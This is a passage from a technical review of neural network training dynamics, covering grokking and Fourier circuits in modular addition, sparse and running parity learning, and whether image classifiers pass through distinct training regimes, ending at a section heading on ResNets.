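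Both measures can be computed only in hindsight, because they require knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues describe the phases of a completed run very well, but they say they have no way to predict when the sudden improvement will come in a new run.

### What later work has changed

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports the general idea that these networks add using waves of a few frequencies, but it has changed the account of how they combine the two numbers. It also raises doubts about when the circuit forms.

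In the formula above, the network has to multiply cosines and sines. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) found that a typical first-layer neuron, in both transformers and plain feedforward networks, adds a wave in a to a wave in b, with no multiplication. It also found that the number of frequencies grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, so a much larger modulus needs only a few more.

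In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) worked out how transformers combine the two numbers' points on the circle. The first layer adds the points as if they were arrows laid end to end. Their sum points midway between the two numbers and shrinks to almost nothing when they lie on opposite sides of the circle. Later steps turn this sum into scores that again form a ring. The researchers conclude that adding the angles directly is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

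Their own networks learned addition modulo 59 from 90% of the pairs, with far weaker weight decay, conditions that are not typical for grokking. But they found the same arrow pattern in a network that other researchers had published as an example of angle addition, which makes the correction more convincing. The correction does little to undermine the restricted and excluded losses, because those measures use the network's output, which still depends on a + b.

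A single neuron of this kind adds poorly, but *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a two-layer network gets the right answer by something like a majority vote. Each neuron's output contains the correct signal plus errors that depend on its phase, meaning how far its wave is shifted. With many neurons and evenly spread phases, most of the errors cancel. In the paper's idealised version, two false peaks remain at 2a and 2b, each half as high as the correct one. For 60 + 80 modulo 113, these would be at 7 and 47. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) gives a related proof that a network with suitable waves and random phases predicts the right sum with a probability that approaches 1 as neurons are added.

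He and colleagues also explain where the frequencies come from. Random initial weights contain a little of every frequency, and the frequencies compete within each neuron as training amplifies them. The one that wins usually starts out relatively strong, with its input and output waves already close to the right alignment. The random seed therefore helps determine which waves each neuron ends up with.

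However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a single neuron trained on the task can fail to settle on one frequency. The training method also matters. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), a network trained with a different learning rule still depends on its leading frequencies, but spreads that dependence over more of them.

The timing reported in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) is the hardest result to reconcile with the three phases. Swaroop trained feedforward networks on addition modulo 97, with 30% of the pairs and a weight decay of 1.0, and saved a checkpoint when training accuracy first reached 99%. Accuracy on unseen pairs was still near zero. Swaroop then extracted the strongest frequency and its phases from each neuron and built a new network with ideal waves in place of the learned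 weights. These rebuilt networks already got a substantial share of the unseen pairs right.

In a harder test, Swaroop labeled 30% of the training pairs with wrong answers. After training, the network got 0.40% of unseen pairs right, but the version rebuilt from its frequencies and phases got 95.8%. Applying the same procedure to random weights confirmed that the extraction was not producing the correct answers on its own.

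This seems to contradict Nanda and colleagues' finding that the restricted loss stays high throughout memorisation. But the restricted loss uses every wave at its actual strength, so a faint wave hardly lowers it. Swaroop's rebuilt networks give all the waves the same height, so a faint one counts as much as a strong one. The frequencies and phases may be largely in place by the end of memorisation, and the waves may then strengthen over thousands of epochs. That would fit both results, although the networks differ in design. It would also mean that circuit formation has no clear beginning.

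### The weight norm doesn't always fall

The L2 norm is the most prominent statistic on the modular addition map, but two studies found that it changes differently as a circuit forms. Nanda and colleagues found that the weights shrink throughout circuit formation. He and colleagues trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23, using 75% of the pairs and a weight decay of 2.0. They divide training into memorisation and two stages of generalisation. In the first generalisation stage, the norm is still growing even as the test loss drops sharply and weight decay removes the weaker frequencies from each neuron. Weight decay becomes the dominant force only from about step 10,000.

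Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, describe another pattern for one-layer transformers. The norm grows quickly during memorisation and then levels off. Before the network generalises, its internal activity gradually concentrates from many directions into a few. They measure the spread with an entropy that runs from 0 to 1. In all ten seeds, the entropy fell below about 0.61 before the network generalised, on average 1,020 steps earlier. It also fell as the Fourier structure grew, with a correlation of −0.82.

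Preventing the fall in entropy delayed generalisation by about 8,300 steps, even with the weight norm held to its usual course. Entropy isn't a complete explanation, since it fell in feedforward networks without any grokking. But it follows the circuit more closely than the weight norm does, and none of the 14 statistics behind the training map measures activity.

The norm can therefore fall, rise or stay level while the network learns to add, depending on the architecture and how the network is trained. A boundary based mainly on the norm may mark circuit formation in one experiment and something else in another.

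### Does any boundary isolate circuit formation?

No state on the six-state map corresponds to circuit formation in every run. States 2 and 5 come between memorisation in state 1 and low loss in state 3, which is when a circuit should form. But the fastest runs go straight from state 1 to state 3 and learn to add as well as the others, so their circuits must form in state 1, in state 3 or partly in each.

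State 1 may also combine several stages. He and colleagues found that memorisation happened in two steps. Their network first learned pairs that appeared in the training set in both orders, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3. Its accuracy on pairs that appeared in only one order fell to zero, and it learned those afterwards.

The three-state demonstration from ICLR Blogposts, which follows a single run of 500 epochs, doesn't isolate circuit formation either. If the boundary between "memorisation" and "generalisation" falls where the validation loss drops, the circuit forms during the "memorisation" state. If it falls earlier, part of circuit formation belongs to "generalisation". The states match the loss curves only roughly, so either is possible. Circuit formation may also be short in this run, because training on 80% of the pairs narrows the gap between memorising and generalising.

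A second analysis in the same post treats the losses on a fixed set of validation examples as a point in space and uses principal component analysis to plot that point's path during training. The path changes direction exactly when the validation loss drops sharply. This confirms when the behaviour changes, but Nanda and colleagues place that change in the cleanup phase, after the circuit has formed.

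The weight statistics probably miss circuit formation. Hu and colleagues leave out the embedding matrix, where the numbers first become points on circles. The L2 norm and the singular values also don't depend on which waves a matrix contains, so replacing five frequencies with five others of the same strength would change neither. In Nanda and colleagues' finished network, the map from neurons to scores needs only ten directions. The singular values could show that a matrix has come to depend on a small number of directions, but not that those directions are useful for addition.

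Hu and colleagues matched their states to memorisation and generalisation using the training and validation losses. In the run that Nanda and colleagues analysed, both losses are flat throughout circuit formation, so this comparison could not have detected it. A better test would compute the restricted and excluded losses at every saved checkpoint and check whether their trends change when the state labels do. Each run would need its own list of frequencies, because the frequencies a network uses depend on the seed. The runs with layer normalisation would be a good place to start, because all 40 pass through the same three states and Hu and colleagues assign no phase of learning to state 1.

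## What happens when a network learns a sparse parity?

The parity, or exclusive-or, of a group of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. In a sparse parity, the label is the parity of only a few bits in a longer string, and the network has to learn which ones from labelled examples. Suppose the string has 40 bits and the label is the parity of bits 3, 17 and 29. If those bits are 1, 0 and 1, the label is 0, whatever the other 37 bits are.

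This rule amounts to a list of three positions, so it is much simpler than the rotations that networks use for modular addition. That makes it easier to check what a network has learned at each checkpoint, and whether a state on a training map corresponds to what was learned.

### Why the loss hides partial progress

There are 9,880 ways to choose 3 bits from 40. A wrong triple matches the label on only half of all strings, so after 20 random strings, the chance that any wrong triple still fits them all is less than 1%. A short program could try every triple almost instantly, but gradient descent can only adjust the weights in small steps that reduce the loss.

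Such changes give very little guidance when the label is a parity. No single bit correlates with the label. When bit 3 is 1, for example, the label is 1 only if bits 17 and 29 are equal, which happens half the time. No pair of bits helps either. Someone who had found bits 3 and 17 but guessed bit 30 instead of 29 would still do no better than chance, because the guess is right only when bits 29 and 30 match, which also happens half the time.

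Hu and colleagues mistakenly describe the task as an AND of three bits, but they were replicating the parity experiments of Barak and colleagues. An AND would be far easier to learn, because each relevant bit would correlate with the label on its own and a network could find the bits one by one. The label would be 1 for a quarter of the strings with a 1 in a given relevant position, and for none of those with a 0 there.

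Any method that relies on slightly noisy correlations provably needs at least on the order of nᵏ measurements to find k relevant bits among n. Learning can be difficult even without bad local minima in the loss landscape. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) rules out one kind of bad local minimum for tree-shaped models that learn the parity of all their input bits, but finds that a model that has learned the parity halfway may still have great difficulty finishing.

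### How the gradient favours the relevant bits

Barak and colleagues showed in 2022 that the gradient can contain information about the relevant bits long before accuracy improves. Their simplest case is a single neuron with every weight set to 1. It outputs the sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. With bits written as +1 and −1, the parity y is the product of the relevant bits, and the gradient for weight i is:

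gᵢ = −E[y · xᵢ · active(x)]

E is the average over all strings, and active(x) is 1 when the neuron is active, which happens when most of the inputs are +1, and 0 otherwise. The product y · xᵢ has k − 1 bits if bit i is relevant, because xᵢ then appears twice and cancels, and k + 1 bits if it is irrelevant. The value of active(x) usually correlates more strongly with the shorter product.

With five bits, two of them relevant, the gradient is −0.1875 for each relevant weight and +0.0625 for each irrelevant one. One update with a learning rate of 1 raises the relevant weights from 1 to 1.1875 and lowers the others to 0.9375. The neuron still can't compute the parity, but its two largest weights are now the ones on the relevant bits.

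The Fourier gap is a margin by which every relevant weight's gradient exceeds every irrelevant weight's in size, here 0.125. The name comes from Fourier analysis, where parities play the role for bit strings that waves play on a circle. In the single-neuron case the gap shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), so measuring it accurately takes roughly nᵏ⁻¹ examples. A small batch gives a much noisier estimate, so the network has to build up the signal over many updates.

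The theory covers fewer cases than the experiments. When the number of relevant bits, k, is odd, as in the usual case of three, the majority function's symmetry makes both correlations zero, so the network needs bias terms to break the symmetry. The main theorem for standard networks assumes an even k, special initial weights and batch sizes that grow with nᵏ. In experiments, networks also learned with ordinary random initial weights and batches of a single example.

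Barak and colleagues also measured the gap during training, for a single neuron with a sine activation and strings short enough that they could check every input. The gap tended to grow, which their theory doesn't explain. In their plots of individual weights, the loss begins to fall visibly only after the relevant weights have overtaken all the others.

An idealised network shows why the improvement then looks sudden. It multiplies three weighted sums, each containing one relevant bit, and the correlation between its output and the label is the product of the three relevant weights. When each of these weights is 0.1, the correlation is only 0.001. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two, so doubling all three makes them grow four times as fast. The weights grow smoothly throughout, but accuracy stays close to chance for nearly all of that time.

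Like the restricted loss for modular addition, the Fourier gap is a progress measure that can't be computed without knowing the answer. Barak and colleagues also tracked a measure that doesn't require the answer, the furthest distance any weight had moved from its starting value. This distance grew during the plateau in a way clearly different from random drift. But they define a progress measure broadly, as anything about the training state that helps predict when a run will converge. The number of steps taken by a program that tries every triple in a fixed order would qualify. The Fourier gap is more informative because it is tied to a mechanism.

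A network can learn a parity without a plateau. In two of the architectures that Barak and colleagues tested, both wide networks with polynomial activations, the error fell steadily from the start. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) proposes a change to the update rule that shortens the plateau for ordinary two-layer networks. A long "no progress" state in a map would therefore reflect the network and optimiser as much as the task.

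### A sparse subnetwork replaces a dense one

In most of their experiments, Barak and colleagues drew new strings for every update, so the networks had nothing to memorise. When they used a small fixed training set instead, they saw grokking. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) looked inside networks trained this way. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 strings of 40 bits each, 3 of which were relevant, and repeated this with five seeds.

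At each stage of training, they removed neurons one after another, starting with those that had the smallest incoming weights and stopping before the network's predictions changed. They called the remaining neurons the active subnetwork. It is large before grokking and shrinks by orders of magnitude as the network begins to generalise. In the five finished networks, it had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons.

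These sizes suggest how the network might compute the parity. Three bits have eight possible patterns, so eight neurons can each detect one. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a six-neuron version. A four-neuron solution exists, but none of their networks learned it. The researchers inferred the algorithm from the neuron counts and did not confirm it by examining the weights.

The neurons that end up in the sparse subnetwork have ordinary norms for most of the memorisation phase. Shortly before the transition, their norms start to grow rapidly while those of most other neurons shrink. Merrill and colleagues attribute the shrinking to weight decay, which becomes the main influence on the weights once the training loss is almost zero. They believe the growth in norm causes the transition, but they observed the two together and did not test this by preventing the growth.

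They also question whether the dense network only memorises, though their evidence comes from modular addition. Before grokking, a network could answer an unseen problem such as 3 + 8 if its training set contained 8 + 3. A state labelled "memorisation" may therefore include some generalisation.

*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) provides more recent support. On sparse parity, the unmodified network fitted its training data at epoch 70 and reached perfect test accuracy at epoch 137. With the added mechanisms, it reached these points at epochs 16 and 18. In the best runs, about 71% of the hidden neurons became inactive, as one would expect if a small subnetwork computed the parity. However, the mechanisms also made the network fit its training data much sooner, so sparsity may not account for all of the improvement.

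### The training map for sparse parity

Hu and colleagues fitted their hidden Markov model to 40 runs on the same kind of task. Their network had one hidden layer of 128 units and learned from 1,000 strings by ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The resulting map has six states and forks near the start of training:

| Route | Generalisation | Change in L2 norm on leaving state 2 |
|---|---|---|
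| 2 → 5 | Fast | Falls |
| 2 → 0 → 5 | Slow | Rises |

As with modular addition, the runs separate soon after memorising the training data. Hu and colleagues classify state 0 as a detour state because some runs skip it and those that spend more time there tend to converge later. As on the modular addition map, the net fall in norm is the same on both routes, so the slow runs also have to reverse their initial rise in norm.

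The work on subnetworks suggests that the overall norm is hard to interpret because it combines the growth of a few useful neurons with the decay of all the rest. It could therefore rise or fall while the same solution forms. The balance probably depends on the network's width, and Merrill and colleagues used nearly eight times as many hidden neurons as Hu and colleagues. A rising norm on the slow route might mean that the dense subnetwork is still growing, but nobody has measured the active subnetwork in each state of this map.

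The 14 statistics suit this task better than modular addition in one respect, because they include the L1/L2 ratio, which falls as a few large weights come to dominate. But they can't show whether those weights belong to the right bits, just as they can't identify the frequencies in modular addition. Swapping the columns for bits 3 and 4 in the first weight matrix would reduce a trained network's accuracy to chance but change only the statistics based on the trace.

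### Describing a network by all of its answers

If the strings are short enough, researchers can avoid this problem by recording the network's answer to every possible input. *Percolation of Data Constraints and Reorganization of Boolean Function States* (Ma, 2026) does this for a small transformer and all 2,048 strings of 11 bits.

The task was running parity, not sparse parity, so the network did not have to find a hidden subset of bits. For each position in an 11-bit string, it had to give the parity of all the bits up to and including that position. For a string that begins 1, 1, 0, 1, the answers begin 1, 0, 0, 1. The short parities are useful steps towards the long ones, since each answer is the exclusive-or of the previous answer and one new bit.

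To measure how orderly the answers are, Ma splits each string after the fifth bit and arranges the answers for one position in a table. The 32 possible beginnings label the rows, and the 64 possible endings label the columns. A smaller table for the parity of four bits, split in the middle, shows the idea:

| First two bits | Ending 00 | Ending 01 | Ending 10 | Ending 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
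| 01 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every row is either the same as the top row or its exact opposite, so a single pattern describes the whole table. A network with less regular answers needs a mixture of patterns. The effective rank counts them, giving more weight to the ones that account for more of the table:

K = 1 / Σ λ²

Each λ is the share of the table that one pattern accounts for, and the shares add up to 1. The correct table has K = 1, and a table with four equally important patterns would have K = 4. Changing one of the 16 answers in the small table raises K to about 1.39.

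A network with a low effective rank can still give wrong answers. One that always answered 0 would also have K = 1. Ma therefore also measures alignment with the true parity, which is the share of the table that follows the correct pattern of flipped and unflipped rows. Alignment is 1 for the correct table, about 0.81 after the single change and 0 for a network that always answers 0. Both measures are averages over the four longest parities that the split table can describe, at positions 8 to 11.

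### Reorganisation, then alignment, then accuracy

In ordinary training on 1,280 examples, the network's answers first became less orderly, then more orderly. The figures below are averages over 24 runs, and accuracy is the share of unseen strings for which the network gets every position right.

| | Epoch 20 | When average rank peaks | When the network generalises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 1.89 | 2.97 | 1.40 |
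| Accuracy | 1.2% | 33.9% | 85.0% |

Accuracy alone gives little information about where a run is in this process. The effective rank ranged from 1.75 to 5.68 among checkpoints with about 20% accuracy, but only from 1.15 to 1.39 among those with about 90%. Two checkpoints with the same low accuracy can thus compute very different functions, which is a good reason not to define states by accuracy.

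To find out what changes first, Ma took 25 networks that had memorised just 64 examples and made copies of each. One copy continued training with 1,216 new examples added, and another with the same number of repeats of the old ones. Comparing the copies separates the effect of new information from that of further training. The differences appeared in this order:

| Difference in the copy with new examples | First detected at update |
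|---|---|
| Lower effective rank | 5 |
| Closer alignment with the true parity | 200 |
| Higher accuracy | 400 |

At update 25, the copies with new examples had an effective rank about 5 lower than the others but were slightly less accurate. They got only 1.5% of the newly added strings entirely right, about the same as for strings they never trained on. The function had therefore changed a lot before the network fitted the new data.

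This early change may not have been progress towards the rule. These networks started with an effective rank of about 9.4, because memorising 64 examples had left their answers to other inputs disorderly. A fall in rank without better alignment could mean only that the memorised solution was breaking down. The timing is also approximate, because Ma saved no checkpoints between updates 100 and 200 or between 200 and 400.

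The strict definition of accuracy, which requires every answer to be correct, probably also contributes to the delay and makes learning look more abrupt. Ma (2026), in *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning*, a companion paper on the same task, followed 16 runs as they approached 80% accuracy by this definition. Twenty epochs before reaching 80%, the runs averaged only 39% but already had 89% of the individual answers right.

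Averaging can have the opposite effect. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), a network learned many sparse parities at once. Each parity's loss dropped sharply, but at different times, and the drop in their weighted total was 22.6 times broader than the typical individual drop. So whether training seems to have distinct stages depends partly on how researchers combine the scores.

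### Losing a rule and learning it again

The most awkward result for a simple state graph is that networks can lose the rule after learning it. Ma trained 30 networks on the 1,280 examples. By epoch 220, 24 of them had passed 80% accuracy and then fallen below 50%, an event that Ma calls a retreat. The averages in the previous table for ordinary training come from these 24 runs. In 20 of them, a later saved checkpoint was back above 80%:

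| Average over the 20 runs | Last checkpoint above 80% | Retreat | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 1.300 | 2.697 | 1.380 |
| Alignment with the true parity | 0.869 | 0.182 | 0.840 |

The training examples stayed the same and were enough to determine the rule, so the networks did not fail for lack of information. The loss was also abrupt, with most of the change in both measures coming in the final epoch (only ten updates) before the retreat checkpoint.

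None of the recovered networks gave exactly the same answers as before. Ma compares the tables of answers with a score that is 1 when they are identical, and the average was 0.846. Two tables with that score would disagree on about 4% of strings, or 82 out of 2,048. These differences don't necessarily mean that a network found a new solution, because the comparison uses the first checkpoint back above 80%. Two networks with no mistakes would give identical answers, but neither network is perfect at that point, so they may have learned the same rule and still make different mistakes.

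The companion paper followed its 16 runs for 600 epochs, and every run lost the rule and regained it at least once. Ma found that such a loss, or retreat, starts with the longest parities. In a separate set of eight retreats, average alignment with the truth fell below one half only from about the fifth position onwards. The networks kept the shorter parities and regained the longer ones in order of length.

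### What a state graph would need to show

A graph of these runs needs edges that lead back from the generalising state. Hu and colleagues' method allows such edges, but Guan's model allows only forward moves, so each move back would have to count as noise or as a new stage of learning.

Returns also make the usual summaries of a run harder to interpret. Convergence time is when accuracy first passes a threshold, so all 16 long runs would count as converged, even though accuracy later fell below 50% in every one. A bag of states ignores order, so it can't distinguish time spent in a state before the network learned the rule from time spent there after the network lost it.

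It isn't obvious that the period before learning and the period in retreat should share a state. If they do, the Markov assumption requires a run in retreat to have the same chance of moving on as a run that has never learned the rule. Recovery seems to be quicker than first learning, which hints that these chances differ. The 24 runs that retreated had taken between 51 and 168 epochs to first generalise. In the companion paper, Ma found that only 38% of the runs in retreat at epoch 100 were in retreat at epoch 150. Quicker recovery would make sense if the network still has the shorter parities. A proper test would compare runs before learning with runs in retreat that have the same effective rank and alignment.

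A map based on weight statistics might not show these events. The optimiser in these experiments, AdamW, seldom moves a weight by much more than the learning rate in one update. At a learning rate of 0.002, ten updates would change a typical weight by about 0.02 at most. That is evidently enough to ruin performance on the longer parities, but it may hardly affect a norm or an average. A hidden Markov model could then smooth over any change that remained.

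How often a network returns to an earlier state also depends on the training set-up, as the forks in modular addition did. A convolutional network on the same task stayed accurate once it had learned. Ma also trained 84 matched pairs of transformers, lowering the learning rate in one run of each pair after it first reached 80%. The network retreated in 29 of the runs with the lower rate and in 56 of the others. Hu and colleagues used a different optimiser and a simpler network for sparse parity, so these results don't show that their runs would also lose the rule. Ma has released the trained networks and training records for running parity, and fitting a training map to such runs would show whether the map's states change when the network's function does.

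## Does training an image classifier pass through distinct regimes?

Unlike addition modulo 113 or the parity of three bits, classifying photographs has no short rule. A network can improve one class or even one image at a time, so the task doesn't require a sudden change. Engineers have also spent years making training reliable for this kind of task.

### Two maps without forks

Hu and colleagues trained two ordinary image classifiers with 40 seeds each: ResNet18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-100, and a network with one hidden layer of 800 units on MNIST. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes, and MNIST has 60,000 handwritten digits. Both maps are linear, with five states for CIFAR-100 and six for MNIST, and all 40 runs of each classifier visit the states in the same order.

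The transitions also resemble one another. On CIFAR-100 the L1 and L2 norms rise at every transition, and the MNIST transitions that Hu and colleagues examined show similar steady increases. For modular addition, the norm falls as the network moves towards generalisation. Training used the same optimiser, learning rate and weight decay in both cases, so those settings alone don't determine whether the norm rises or falls.

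The runs even divide their time among the states in nearly the same way. The average distance between two runs is 0.028 for CIFAR-100 and 0.063 for MNIST, compared with 0.496 for the original modular addition runs. The remaining differences have no detectable relation to convergence time. On CIFAR-100, the share of time spent in each state explains 9.4% of the variance in convergence time. Four random predictors would explain about 10% with 40 runs, and the five shares amount to four free predictors because they add up to 1.

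The CIFAR-100 runs are clearly alike, but their similarity doesn't show that the five states are distinct regimes. The norms rise throughout training, so the states may only divide a steady increase into parts. Hu and colleagues don't match any of the states to a stage such as memorisation, and they describe the learning as smooth.

Growing weights may not even change what ResNet18 computes. The network uses batch normalisation, which subtracts the average of a layer's values over the batch and divides by their standard deviation. If every weight in the layer doubles, the standard deviation doubles too, and the result stays the same. The norms and singular values of nearly all the layers could therefore grow without changing the network's outputs. This doesn't apply to the MNIST network, which doesn't use batch normalisation.

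### The ResNet that forks

Hu and colleagues then removed batch normalisation from ResNet18, along with its residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that the gradient can bypass the layer. They trained the altered network on CIFAR-100 with 40 seeds. The map now forks at state 3, where every run starts:

| Edge | Runs | Mean convergence step | Changes in the three most influential statistics |
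|---|---|---|---|
| 3 → 2 | 29 of 40 | 3,530 ± 460 | Average singular value −0.17, L1 norm −0.18, L1/L2 −2.12 |
| 3 → 1 | 12 of 40 | 7,260 ± 3,010 | Average singular value +0.67, L2 norm +0.74, L1 norm +0.63 |

The counts add up to 41 because a run can go from state 3 to state 1, return to state 3 and then go to state 2, which puts it in both rows. If every run used at least one of the two edges, exactly one run used both.

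Convergence times also varied much more among the slow runs, with a spread of about 41% of the mean, compared with 13% for the fast runs. Some of the "slow" runs were therefore probably not very slow. Neither figure is comparable with the standard ResNet's, because Hu and colleagues set the accuracy threshold at 40% for the altered network and 60% for the standard one.

The norms rise on the slow edge, as they did on the slow route for sparse parity. But they also rise throughout the standard CIFAR-100 runs, which all learn reliably. A rising norm is therefore not a general sign of slow learning, and its meaning changes when batch normalisation is removed.

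The photographs, the classes and the number of seeds stayed the same, so the fork must come from the change to the network. Stabilising modular addition removed its forks. Hu and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to the seed is not a feature of the tasks they studied. This is right in that each of the two tasks can produce either kind of map, but the effect of changing the network may still depend on the task. For example, the same stripped-down ResNet might learn MNIST without any fork. Hu and colleagues also removed both components together, so the experiment doesn't show whether removing just one would have been enough.

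### Networks learn the same images first

A linear map based on weight statistics shows that runs change in similar ways, but not whether they learn the same things at the same time. To test this directly, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained many copies of a network and recorded which images each copy got right after every epoch.

The copies learned the images in nearly the same order. After a few epochs, 27 copies of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, were all wrong on most images and all right on a small fraction. As training continued, images moved from the first group to the second. Hacohen and colleagues found the same pattern with 20 networks on CIFAR-100 and 100 on MNIST. If the copies had learned independently, then once each got half of the images right, about half of the copies would have been right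 on a typical image, rather than all of them being right on the same half of the images.

They then scored each image by the share of copies that classified it correctly, averaged over training, so images learned early have high scores. The scores from two separate sets of 13 ResNet-50s correlated at 0.99. Scores from ResNet-50 correlated at 0.97 with those from DenseNet and at 0.87 with those from AlexNet, an older network with nearly twice the error rate.

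Averaging over 13 copies removes much of the variation between individual runs, so 0.99 overstates how well two single runs would agree. The usual correction for averaged scores is:

r₁ = r / (13 − 12r)

With r = 0.99, this gives about 0.88 for two single runs, which is still very high.

The shared order depends on both the network and the data. When Hacohen and colleagues shuffled the labels at random, the networks memorised the images in different orders. The order also varied from run to run on some artificial datasets that the networks could learn well. On CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, the networks' order had a correlation of only 0.35 with that of AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers, so which images are learned first depends partly on the learning method.

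*When Deep Classifiers Agree* (2021) used a stricter measure, dividing the number of images that all five networks got right by the number that at least one got right. Five independent networks, each with 50% accuracy, would score about 0.03. The networks agreed by this measure too, and to a similar degree whether they had the same architecture or different ones.

More recent work has found a weaker pattern in fine-tuning, where a network already trained on one dataset is trained further on another. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, fine-tuned a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer on retinal scans and photographs of birds. They measured how quickly each network forgot an image after first classifying it correctly. Over ten seeds, the rank correlation of these forgetting speeds between runs of the same architecture was 0.37 to 0.59. On the retinal scans, it was 0.45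 for one architecture and 0.59 for the other, but 0.30 between the two architectures.

These correlations concern forgetting rather than first learning, so they are not directly comparable with those of Hacohen and colleagues. They do show that some images never stay learned. Daga and Ramu found that the networks often forgot an image and then learned it again. Fewer than 1% of images showed the steady decline expected from a forgetting curve.

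Two runs may also get the same images right for different reasons. *Why Does It Look There?* (2026) compared two MNIST runs that received the training data in different orders. To tell a 2 from a 7, one network first used the corner at the centre right of the 7, while the other first used a dot near the top. The second network mistook more 7s for 2s. Two runs are too few to show how common this is, but networks that start getting images right in the same order evidently don't always use the same features.

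### Broad categories come before specific ones

Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, offer one account of what the shared order is. They trained networks on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then checked how often an answer at least fell in the right broad group. The groups were artefacts (522 classes), animals (398) and other things (80). A network that mistakes one breed of dog for another still counts as right, because both are animals.

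ResNet-50 reached 95% of its best accuracy on these groups in 6 epochs, compared with 64 for random groups of the same sizes. The random groups serve as a control because any three groups are easier to predict than 1,000 classes, and the random ones are as easy to guess as the real ones. The real groups also had an advantage on CIFAR-100, where Malashin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and used the dataset's own 20 groups.

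This order does not divide training into separate stages for broad and specific categories. Accuracy on the three groups kept rising until the end of training, while the network was also learning the individual classes. Smaller groups generally took longer to learn than larger ones, which suggests a continuous range from broad to specific. Malashin and colleagues also tested two simple explanations for the order, and their results supported neither. The early layers, which tend to settle first, were never as good at recognising the broad groups as the later layers. Recognising the groups also did not depend less on fine visual detail in the first part of training.

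*Position* (2026) describes a related order in which networks learn the statistics of the data. They first use differences between the average images of each class, then the way pairs of values vary together, and only later more complex patterns. The paper also mentions a less interesting possibility, that networks learn common patterns first and common patterns tend to be simple. This could also explain the broad groups, since a feature shared by hundreds of animal classes appears far more often than one that distinguishes two breeds of dog.

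A network's internal features also become more specific. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs. At each checkpoint they used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent another network's internal activity as a few active features from a large set. They called a feature class-specific if it responded more than twice as strongly to one class as to any other.

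| Epoch | Class-specific features | All active features | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 825 | 8% |
| 100 | 259 | 959 | 27% |
| 200 | 401 | 1,308 | 31% |
| 300 | 461 | 1,406 | 33% |

Most of the increase in the share came in the first 100 epochs. Järve and colleagues also found that features moved between layers mainly early in training, more often towards the input than away from it, and that the deeper layers settled first. This looks like rapid change that gradually slows down, although a sudden jump could easily fall between the four checkpoints. The results come from one training run per dataset, so they don't show whether other seeds would follow the same course.

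Training runs can follow the same path without passing through distinct states. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) tracked networks' predictions during training. The predictions of networks with different architectures, sizes, optimisers and initial weights all stayed close to the same surface, which had few dimensions compared with the space of possible predictions. If similar runs followed such a surface and a model divided their path into segments, one would expect a linear training map.

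### Digits that disappear as regularisation rises

*Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner, 2025) makes a much stronger claim of discrete change. It reports five sudden transitions on MNIST, each changing which digits the network can recognise, and traces them to saddles. It uses "phase transition" in the stricter sense from physics.

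Their method adds a penalty for large weights, called L2 regularisation, to the network's error E:

L(θ) = E(θ) + β‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose one network has an error of 0.1 and a squared norm of 1,000, and another has an error of 0.5 and a squared norm of 600. Their losses are equal when β is 0.001. The first network has the lower loss below that value, and the second has the lower loss above it. If no network in between has a lower loss than both, the best solution jumps from the first to the second as β rises past 0.001.

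Ersoy and colleagues started with a trained network and β = 0. They raised β slightly, trained the network until it stopped improving, and repeated this many times. The error jumped at five values of β, and at each jump the network's accuracy on one or more digits changed sharply. Three networks that started from different solutions gave indistinguishable curves. Raising the learning rate tenfold didn't move the jumps, which is good evidence that they come from the landscape rather than the optimiser.

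The saddles come from places where the error curves downwards in some direction. The penalty adds 2β to the curvature in every direction (the paper gives β, a slip that does not affect the argument). If the error has curvature −0.01 in some direction, the sum of error and penalty still curves downwards in that direction while β is below 0.005, and a saddle there can separate two solutions like a pass between valleys. Ersoy and colleagues looked for such a direction near the fourth transition and found one.

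These transitions occur as β changes from one network to the next, not over the course of training. Each point on their curves is a network that has finished training with a particular β, whereas β stays fixed throughout an ordinary run. Ersoy and colleagues leave open how their path relates to the one an optimiser follows during training. A network trained in the usual way might learn the digits in the reverse of the order in which a rising penalty removes them, or learn several at once.

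The five transitions do not clearly correspond to the five edges between the six states of Hu and colleagues' MNIST map, because they are only the large transitions, and smaller ones appear on closer inspection. Ersoy and colleagues also used networks with two hidden layers, while the map comes from networks with one. They note that networks with one hidden layer have a milder kind of transition, without the jump.

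### Counting reorganisations in ResNets

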